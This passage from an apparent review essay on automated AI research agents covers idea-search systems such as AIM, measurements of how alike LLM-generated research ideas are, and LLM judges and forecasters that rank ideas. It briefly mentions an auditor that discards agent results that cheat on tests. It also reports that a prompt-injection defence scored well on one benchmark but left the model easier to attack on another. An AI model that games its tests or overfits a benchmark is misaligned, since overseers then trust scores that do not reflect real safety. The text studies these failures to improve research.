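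AIM replaces both parts with requests to a language model. After generating about ten feasible ideas, it repeats these steps:

1. It sorts all the ideas so far into two to five clusters, each a broad direction. Ideas may change clusters as results come in.
2. It ranks the clusters by promise, using their themes, the number of ideas tried and the average and best scores. It then ranks the untried ideas within each cluster.
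3. For each parallel branch of the search, it decides whether to exploit a productive cluster or explore a neglected one. It makes the same choice within the cluster, where exploiting means picking a top-ranked idea and exploring means picking a low-ranked one, preferably with a new mechanism.
4. A separate agent implements each chosen idea and can test and revise its code several times.
5. An auditor discards results that cheat, solve the wrong problem or do nothing useful. If the code works but doesn't match the idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code.
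6. AIM records lessons from the results and adds new ideas by refining good ones, combining them, repairing failures or starting in a new direction. It then decides how many branches to run next.

One task was to choose 5,000 training examples from 50,000 to improve a small model's ability to follow instructions. In the third round, AIM had 33 ideas in four clusters. The top cluster was about balancing the data by source and other labels, and its best idea so far had scored 0.377. One branch tried the top-ranked idea in that cluster, which also balanced the length of the answers, and scored 0.119. Another tried the fifth of the six ranked ideas, which grouped examples by the words they contained, and tied the best score, a result AIM would have missed if it had strictly followed its own ranking.

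AIM relies on the language model's judgement of what remains unexplored, whereas real Bayesian optimisation uses a calibrated estimate of uncertainty. For every branch, the model must state whether it is exploring or exploiting. This is a compromise between the fixed rules of evolutionary search and the free choice that Wen and colleagues preferred. AIM explored more in early rounds and exploited more in later ones.

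Choi and colleagues tested AIM on ten programming and machine learning tasks, running every solution. On five tasks about making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0%, against 65.4% for the best earlier system, ScientistOne. On five longer tasks, AIM averaged 55.8% and ScientistOne 50.9%. About two thirds of that 4.9-point gap came from the data selection task, where AIM scored 62% and ScientistOne 45%. AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system that repeatedly refines its best program, scored 83% on the same task. Choi and colleagues suspect that small adjustments to one recipe matter more on this task than different strategies, which would favour AdaEvolve's approach.

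AIM also reached ScientistOne's best score up to 3.1 times faster in wall-clock time. On the Flash Attention task, which is to speed up a core calculation in language models, ScientistOne took 3.5 hours to reach its best score of 86%. AIM passed all the other systems' best scores within about two hours and reached 90.5% after 3.3 hours. However, AIM tended to need more experiments than other systems to reach its own best score, probably because it tries many directions at the start.

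Removing parts of AIM on Flash Attention gives some idea of which ones matter:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.5% |
| Predicted scores instead of ranks | 89.3% |
| No stated choice between exploring and exploiting | 89.2% |
| No auditor | 87.6% |
| No clusters or ranks | 85.9% |
| Clusters based on embedding distance | 83.4% |

These are averages of three runs on one task. The last two have standard errors of almost three points, so the order of the versions is uncertain. Still, the poor result for embedding distance is a reason to be cautious about using it to manage a search, since texts with similar wording may describe methods that work for different reasons.

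### When broad coverage pays

Choi and colleagues also work out how many directions a search should try. Suppose there are K possible directions, G of them are good enough, and nothing indicates in advance which ones. If a team tries C different directions, its chance of including at least one good one is

P = 1 − C(K − G, C) / C(K, C)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They also derive a simpler rule, that a success chance of at least 1 − δ is certain if

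C ≥ (K / G) · ln(1/δ)

The number of directions needed depends on the ratio K/G. If one direction in 20 is good, the simple rule gives 46 directions for a 90% chance of success, as long as that many exist.

The exact formula often gives a smaller number. If 20 of 40 directions are good, trying four gives at least a 90% chance of finding a good one. If only two are good, it takes 27 directions to reach 90%. With two good directions, nine agents working on nine different directions would have a 40% chance that at least one was good. If the agents converged on three directions before any of them succeeded, the chance would be only 15%.

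A good literature survey lowers K/G by ruling out weak directions in advance. This may be why variety seemed to matter more on weak-to-strong supervision than on the well-studied failures.

The formula assumes that one attempt shows whether a direction is good. But an agent may first need to fix bugs and adjust settings, and each extra direction leaves less time for that. AIM therefore gives every chosen idea several runs, up to twelve on the fast tasks. If AARs gave each idea twelve half-hour training runs, five agents could test at most 40 ideas in 48 hours, whereas Chen and colleagues' teams tested about 160 methods each on average. Testing fewer ideas more thoroughly would reduce the risk of dropping a good one after a single bad run, but would leave more directions untried.

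Choi and colleagues' evidence for the theory is indirect. On Flash Attention, where many strategies are possible but few are fast, systems that search over ideas covered a wider range of solutions than systems that search directly over code. The difference was smaller on a sorting task, where the strategy is largely fixed. But Choi and colleagues did not vary one system's coverage while holding everything else constant, and one of the systems that search over ideas had the lowest score on Flash Attention.

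### Reducing duplication across a community

Many agents or researchers may get the same suggestion, even if it is a sensible one for each of them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called DivAlign. "Align" here refers to the fit between a researcher and an idea, not to AI alignment.

DivAlign builds a profile of each researcher and generates five ideas for them. A language model scores how well each idea fits, based on whether the researcher could carry it out, understands the relevant literature and would learn something new. The system then fills a list with one idea per researcher, at each step adding the idea with the highest value of

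fit − λ · (similarity to the closest idea already chosen)

With λ = 0.2, an idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66. An idea with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.70, so it ranks higher despite its slightly lower fit.

Xu and colleagues tested this with profiles of 95 AI researchers. When each researcher received the idea that suited them best, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. The penalty lowered the similarity to 0.608, while average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. When DivAlign generated only one idea per researcher, the similarity was 0.706 even with detailed profiles, so much of the improvement depended on having several ideas to choose from.

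When Xu and colleagues generated ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the similarity between ideas without the penalty rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Duplication also increased with the number of researchers, which is a bad sign for plans to run very large numbers of AARs.

Sixteen human researchers compared sets of ideas without knowing their source. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often than those from a simple prompt, for both quality and variety. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result shows only that a community can avoid duplicates with almost no loss of apparent fit. The same rule would be easy to try on a team of AARs, since Chen and colleagues' agents already ranked several candidates before choosing one. In each round, a coordinator could pick one candidate per agent, with a penalty for overlap.

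### Differences between these tasks and alignment

For most of the tasks with real outcomes, the score measures the goal itself, such as the speed of a program that gives the right answers. An alignment benchmark is only a stand-in for the goal, as Chen and colleagues' audits showed. AIM's auditor can catch code that cheats on a test, but it can't detect when the test measures the wrong thing. In that case, AIM's ranking would direct a growing share of the budget to the wrong cluster, and faster than a less organised search would.

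Results can also differ greatly between tasks within machine learning. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used automated search on two problems and ran every idea. In the first, which was to train a small model further for mathematical reasoning, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best human expert's 68.8%. In the second, which was to train a language model from scratch as quickly as possible, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human expert's solution took only 2.1. Most of the remedies that AARs have tested also train an existing model further, so the first result is probably the better guide to them.

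Another reason variety may protect agents from failure less in alignment research than it did on MLE-bench is that the methods they try may have more in common. An agent that can't get T5 to work can still train a decision tree, which has little in common with T5. But the two weak-to-strong methods that failed on new data both relied on the strong model's own judgement.

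## Measurements of how varied AI-generated ideas are

In the alignment runs, agents converged while reading one another's results, so their shared forum is an obvious possible cause. But language models also repeat themselves when they work alone. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, sampled thousands of ideas and found that most were duplicates. Yet human experts rated the system's individual ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts. Both findings can be true because a reviewer who reads one idea can't see how often the model would have repeated it, so variety has to be measured over a whole set.

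### Ideas from 155 research areas

The largest such measurement is Tang and Yang's set of 219,655 ideas, which covers 155 research areas, from error-correcting codes to lithium-ion batteries. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers. A language model then produced one idea through one of five frameworks:

- **Zero-shot** makes a single request.
- **AIScientist** criticises and revises its idea over five rounds.
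- **ResearchAgent** develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, and scores each stage.
- **AgentLaboratory** simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student.
- **Co-Scientist** has competing hypotheses face each other in a tournament.

All the frameworks except the first could also search for more papers. Every framework included a request for novelty, and AgentLaboratory's prompt used the phrase "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

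Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, so that format and style would count for less. They then compared the two sets in four ways:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in one area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
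| Share of next year's frequent topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The breadth measure uses the starting papers as the human papers, while the other measures use later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

Breadth was lower than the human figure for every framework and every model, and in 11 of the 12 scientific fields. In mathematics, the AI ideas were slightly more spread out, but the difference was not significant. The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers even though most of the ideas compared began from different papers. An area had about 74 sets of starting papers on average, so only about 1% of the pairs of ideas shared a set.

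More elaborate frameworks produced ideas further from their starting papers. Zero-shot ideas had an average distance of 0.265, while AgentLaboratory's averaged 0.382, not far below the human figure. But AgentLaboratory also had the lowest breadth of the five, meaning its ideas tended to move away from the starting papers in similar directions, so telling each agent to be more original may not make a team's ideas more varied.

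Topic coverage is the share of the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers that also appear in the ideas. It is a doubtful measure of exploration, because an original idea that nobody else works on that year adds nothing to the score. ResearchAgent had the greatest breadth of the five frameworks but the lowest topic coverage (23.4%), while the simple zero-shot prompt had the highest topic coverage (33.1%).

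The citation score deserves even less weight. A paper's citations are only weakly linked to those of its neighbours, and the reported figures are also inconsistent. The overall AI score (0.387) is lower than the score of any individual framework (0.411 to 0.427), which is impossible if it is an ordinary average of those scores. Tang and Yang also describe the human score in one place as the papers' own citations and in another as those of their neighbours. The reported gap of 21.3% exaggerates the difference in citations because the scores are differences between logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, a gap of 0.105 means roughly 10% fewer citations.

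### How fair the human comparison is

Publication removes many near-duplicate ideas, because researchers usually drop a project when they learn that someone has already done it, and reviewers reject papers for the same reason. Tang and Yang removed only failed runs from the AI set. Deleting near-duplicate AI ideas before the comparison would show how much of the gap this difference explains. The papers also reflect what researchers learned from experiments, whereas the agents stopped at a proposal.

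The comparison can't show that a model is less imaginative than a person, because many people with different training, equipment and data wrote the human papers, while only five models wrote all the AI ideas. A single researcher asked for thousands of ideas would repeat themselves too. The comparison is more relevant to plans for replacing a community of researchers with many copies of one model.

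The distance measure also favours the human papers. A later paper may cite one of the five starting papers only for a dataset, while an agent received all five as the basis for its idea. An idea that combines several papers will usually lie between them, which reduces both its distance from their centre and the spread of the whole set of ideas.

Asking for one idea per run may have reduced variety further, since a model that can see its earlier ideas can avoid repeating them. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, GPT-4o's product ideas had a diversity score of 0.679 when it wrote them in batches, but 0.452 when it wrote each in a separate session.

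Four small open models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, accounted for 99% of the runs. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, was run only on papers from 2022. Its breadth was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, the largest gap of any model. This result comes from one model on a small subset, but it gives no reason to expect that more capable models will automatically produce more varied ideas.

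### The kinds of idea that models prefer

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tested stronger models and sorted ideas into categories rather than relying on embedding distances. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. They then gave those works to nine models and asked each for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, labelled every idea, including its own, using seven categories for why the idea was worth pursuing and seven for how it would make its contribution.

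| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Works mainly by combining or unifying approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness over motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness over approaches | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Evenness here is entropy divided by its maximum. For motivations, the human papers' evenness is equivalent to using about 6.1 of the seven categories equally, and the models' evenness to using 2.9 to 4.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the models on this measure, so the stronger models did better but still scored well below the human papers.

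A closer analysis of two of the models found that about a third of their ideas were mainly proposals to integrate one thing with another, compared with 2.4% of human ideas. People proposed replacing a specific component of an existing method in 9.1% of their ideas, compared with 0.9% for the models.

The prompt encouraged combination by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings, and giving two of the models summaries of the full papers didn't weaken it. But the models still had to start from a handful of papers, and the human ideas again came from many authors and had passed peer review. The preference for combining may be weaker when an agent starts from an observed failure and can run experiments.

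Letting a model reason at length before answering made its ideas less varied. The share of ideas motivated by connecting lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. In that study, models kept listing ideas for a scientific question until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas without extended reasoning and 31 to 35 with it.

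The difference between the tasks may explain this. Mathur and colleagues' models could see their earlier ideas and had to avoid repeating them, so reasoning could help them find alternatives. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's models wrote one idea each, so reasoning may have led them more reliably to the kind they already tended to produce. An AAR that ranks its candidate ideas and keeps only the top one is closer to the second task.

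### Possible causes of the sameness

Agents may generate similar ideas because they read the same papers, because training has made them more likely to give typical answers, or because their models were trained on much the same text. Only the effect of reading the same papers has been tested directly on research ideas.

For *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) collected 45,000 ideas from ten open models on 15 machine learning topics, including alignment and interpretability. Models received either the topic alone or the topic and eight papers. The researchers chose papers in five ways, put together ten sets for each way, and had each model write five ideas from each set.

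Wang and colleagues found that ideas from a single set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. But when they pooled the ideas from all ten sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers. The fifth, which followed chains of citations, gave no benefit, probably because its sets were much like one another. Reading can therefore broaden a team's ideas if its agents read different papers.

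Wang and colleagues also estimated which papers most influenced each idea by removing one paper at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions for the text of the finished idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts of the proposal, from its motivation to its validation plan. Two ideas from the same set shared their most influential paper for a given part about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

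Some of this came from the order of the papers. Even after shuffling, the first paper in the list accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. A team could therefore give each agent the same papers in a different order with almost no extra effort, although Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this would help.

In the experiments on ten alignment failures, all five agents in a team read the same survey. Giving each agent a different part of the literature might keep their ideas different for longer. It could also make the ideas worse, since an agent might miss the most useful published method. Wang and colleagues found only small average differences in quality between the ways of choosing papers, but a language model judged the written proposals and nobody implemented them.

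Shared reading can't fully explain the similarity, because the ideas written without papers were less varied than the ideas pooled from different sets of papers. The models evidently tend towards certain ideas even when they aren't given papers. Preference training is a plausible cause, since human raters tend to reward typical answers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the similarity it found between models' hypotheses to preference training. But the experiment compared only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from the effect of the text the models learned from earlier.

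That text may also matter because, as Bisht and colleagues point out, the published record leaves out most failed experiments and much practical knowledge. Models trained on it will tend to learn the same well-documented successes and little about which neglected approaches have already failed. Comparing one model at successive stages of training, with the same prompts and papers, would help separate these causes.

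### Similarity between different models

Using several models should help if sameness comes from one model's habits, but it will help less if different developers' models share those habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for shared habits by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They reported 25 models in detail. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but did not test either.

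These similarities are high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. When they measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models.

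Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8 about two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. The answers were also highly concentrated in content, with 90.2% of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models comparing it to a river.

It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline.

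*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, wording and structure, and found that they tended to say similar things in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more like one another on most of the measures that changed significantly, while different models moved further apart. Adding a second model may therefore add more variety than it used to. But many of these measures concern form, and a team gains little from two differently worded descriptions of the same experiment.

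### Whether mixing models helps

Bisht and colleagues tested whether mixing models makes research hypotheses more varied. They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. For materials science, hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated hypotheses from one model. The figures for biology were 0.69 and 0.76.

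The paper also reports a Vendi score, which uses these similarities to estimate how many distinct items a set contains. For ten hypotheses, the score is 1 if all are identical and 10 if none resembles another. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models, instead of ten from one model, raised the score from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

The increases of 24% and 19% are modest, but ten models could score below four even if each had a different idea. Ten hypotheses with a similarity of 0.70 between every pair would score only about 3.2, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that level of similarity between answers with different ideas. The right baseline for research hypotheses may be different. Without that baseline, the scores show that mixing helped but not how many distinct hypotheses it added.

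Other comparisons also found that using different models added some variety. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models had an average distance of 0.570, still below the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different frameworks were about as far apart (0.572), so changing the framework added about as much variety as changing the model.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports a more encouraging result for product ideas. A pool drawn equally from four vendors' models had a diversity of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the human figure of 0.773. But the most varied model scored 0.756 alone, so pooling added little. The four models averaged about 0.74 individually, so pooling is most useful to a team that doesn't know which model is the most varied.

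Mathur and colleagues found that combinations of models listed a larger number of acceptable ideas per scientific question than any single model. Individual models were strong in different fields, so a combination could draw on all of them. But some combinations also used more computation, which alone could have increased the number of ideas.

None of these studies tested whether the ideas worked, so they can't show whether ideas from different models fail for different reasons. Researchers could test whether mixing models helps a team find a better method by running the proposals of a mixed-model team and a single-model team on the same alignment failure, several times each.

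## Studies of how well ideas are ranked

A varied set of ideas is useful only if the team can find the good ones. Before any experiment, the team has only written proposals and must rank them to choose which ideas to test. Once it has scores, it must rank the ideas again to choose which results to build on.

Models now write proposals too quickly for people to do the first ranking by reading them all. In about 30 minutes, an automated research assistant called Liz Lemma turned two papers into four new ones on the incentives of chatbots that carry advertising. It then wrote more papers in response to well-known work on alignment. Its user found the papers complete and well reasoned but flawed, with some conclusions that don't follow. The user suggested putting the papers to a vote, then having annotators revise the winners and a committee approve them, but left open whether people or models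 would do this work.

### Judges and tournaments

An LLM judge can score each proposal separately or compare proposals two at a time. When comparing, the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a 7 out of 10, but 150 proposals form 11,175 pairs. A tournament compares only some of these pairs. In a Swiss tournament, for example, each round pairs every proposal with one that has a similar win-loss record, so five rounds take 375 comparisons.

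Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that ranks scientific hypotheses by Elo rating, as chess federations rank players. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. For each match, a language model simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks the better one. The standard Elo formula first converts the two ratings into A's expected score:

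E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A's new rating is then

R_A + K · (S − E)

where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far a single match can move a rating. Suppose a new hypothesis with a rating of 1200 meets one with 1300. Its expected score is 0.36. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a win raises it by 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points, to 1220.5, and its opponent drops to 1279.5. A defeat would cost it only 11.5 points, because the ratings already predicted one.

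Co-Scientist compares its top-ranked hypotheses in debates of several turns and the rest in a single turn. It also picks new and top-ranked hypotheses for matches more often. This saves computation, but a good hypothesis that loses its first matches has fewer chances to move up the ranking.

An Elo rating measures what the judge prefers. More matches make the rating more precise, but they don't correct for a judge that prefers the wrong things. Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones, but Gottweis and colleagues point out that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

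Laboratory tests are better evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses. Oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. Because all five were highly ranked, the result doesn't show whether lower-ranked drugs would have done worse.

Judges can also favour whichever proposal they read first. Gottweis and colleagues found that asking for a debate instead of a simple comparison reduced this bias. Another remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a draw if the verdict changes.

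*CytoCoScientist* (2026), which describes a system for biological research, uses Elo ratings only to decide which hypotheses to test first. In each round, the system tests the four top-rated hypotheses on patient data. It records each prediction before it has the numbers, and separately reports cases where the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. These records would also let a team check, over many rounds, whether the hypotheses its judge rates highly tend to succeed.

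### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts have trouble ranking proposals too. In the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, the AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Experts who didn't know the source of each idea found the system's ideas more novel than human ones and, on average, rated them higher for excitement and expected effectiveness.

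*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether those ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the earlier study. People had written 19 of these ideas, and the AI system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated the other 24. The ideas covered seven topics in language processing, including safety. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's.

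| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. But the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better. They scored significantly higher on everything except novelty if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but each project had four or five reviewers judging the same work. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

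The AI ideas' ratings may have dropped further because a tournament had already selected those ideas for how good they looked as written proposals. If the experts liked the same features as the tournament's judge, their first ratings would have been too high. This form of the winner's curse would affect any system that generates thousands of ideas and submits the most attractive.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of its drop is a poor guide to how current models would do. The result for the human raters is more likely to remain true. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and it was moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. Noise in both sets of ratings probably explains some of this, but a team that picked ideas by such ratings would have gained little.

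### Predicting which idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models can predict which of two ideas will work better. Ratings for excitement or novelty don't measure this directly. The researchers took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and removed the results. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult summaries of earlier papers.

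Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar test from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model (8 billion parameters).

| Test | Model trained on past results | Model without this training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,585 pairs from papers | 77% | About 52% (GPT-4.1) | – |
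| 45 harder pairs on language processing | 64.4% | – | 48.9% |
| 869 leaderboard pairs on language processing | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) | – |
| 705 leaderboard pairs from other fields | 45.7% | 46.0% (GPT-5) | – |

The experts' figure is based on the majority vote of five researchers per pair, so even a panel did no better than chance. However, the trained model got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did. Using the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the same 45 pairs determined who was best.

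In both studies, the models judged each pair twice, once in each order, and an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. The experts had to answer only once. A model that made a new random guess each time would score 25%, so a score of 52% from an untrained model may reflect some skill, although Wen, Si and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing.

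Training on past results helped less in unfamiliar fields. Mule and colleagues' model scored 31 points lower outside language processing and lost its whole lead over GPT-5. GPT-5 also scored 15 points lower, so some of the drop came from harder questions. The test on other fields included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the leaderboard test on language processing left out.

Published methods all worked well enough for someone to report them, whereas many of an AAR's candidates fail. Wen, Si and colleagues also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, including some from an AI system, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

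*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on new ideas. Three models proposed and implemented changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench tasks. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 ideas, given the task, the current code and score, the idea and the code change.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Correct direction | Top-ranked idea's gain, as a share of the best idea's |
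|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is the square root of R², which is the correlation r between predicted and actual value. As noted earlier, the expected gain from picking the best of n ideas is proportional to r. Opus 5.5's r is about twice Kimi K3's, so a team that can test only one idea would expect about twice the benefit from Opus 5.5's pick.

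These figures probably overstate how well an agent would rank its own candidates. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse, so that outcomes would vary widely. Telling a harmful change from a helpful one is easier than choosing among ten changes that all look helpful. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on recognising dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

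All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. An agent that dropped every idea with a small predicted gain could therefore discard some of its best ideas, even if it ranked them in roughly the right order. The models showed no detectable preference for their own ideas, which reduces one concern about letting an AAR rank its own proposals.

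More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. Seeing the code also helped them. A team could therefore have an agent write the code for several candidates before choosing which to train, at least where training takes much longer than coding.

None of these tests used alignment methods scored by audits. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster for alignment research to pick the most promising ideas for experiments that take days. Their agents' written methods and scores could serve as a first training set.

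### Choosing a series of experiments

Researchers usually have some results to draw on when they rank ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments one after another, learning from each result. The model designs the experiments, and the same separate agent writes the code in every run, so the model's coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The benchmark has eight tasks, including one type on making models robust to adversarial prompts, and each run gets 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert on each task set the baseline.

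The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. This is much stronger evidence of research taste than the earlier studies of written ideas, because the model's choices led to measured results.

Most of what makes the tasks good for measurement, such as quick scoring with little noise, also makes them unlike fuzzy alignment work. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and removed access to validation scores. The score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts had worked with scores, so the model and the experts weren't compared under equal conditions. The drop still suggests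 that part of the models' taste depends on having a score to follow.

The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one early unless there was a bug.

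Instructions can change some of these habits. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment ended. With this instruction, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping a run in advance. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval includes zero.

### Novelty before and after testing

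Rankings often reward novelty, which a judge can misjudge if it doesn't know the literature. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reviewing agent ideas that others had already published. The agent rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Many systems may have this problem, since Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 research systems reported any method for verifying novelty.

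A search can show that nobody has published an idea, but an approach that several groups have tried and abandoned without publishing will also look new. The judge in Chen and colleagues' novelty filter had to name the closest papers and ignore whether the method would work. That was reasonable for a filter, because the experiment would test whether the method worked.

An idea still counts as novel after testing if the method works because of its new part. Suppose an agent adds an unusual penalty to ordinary preference optimisation and closes 40% of the headroom. If the method still closes 40% without the penalty, the agent has found a good version of a known method. Checking this takes one more training run, which is practical when a run lasts half an hour.

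Methods that get the best measured results tend to be less novel than judges' ratings of proposals might suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web search classify 540 of the solutions that AI agents submitted in *TasteVal*, and it found none with a structural component that was missing from the literature. There were also none among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the human experts' solutions also relied on published work, with 72% combining published components and 20% following an existing recipe.

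The more successful runs contained more combinations and more modified components. No winner was an invention, so a ranking that favoured modest changes to known methods would have suited these tasks better than one that demanded invention. However, the eight tasks, with 40 GPU-hours each, may not have needed inventions, so this is weak guidance for alignment problems on which known methods fail.

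### What a leaderboard can and can't rank

A ranking of ideas by their test results is only as reliable as the test. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection and scored its methods on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became easier to attack.

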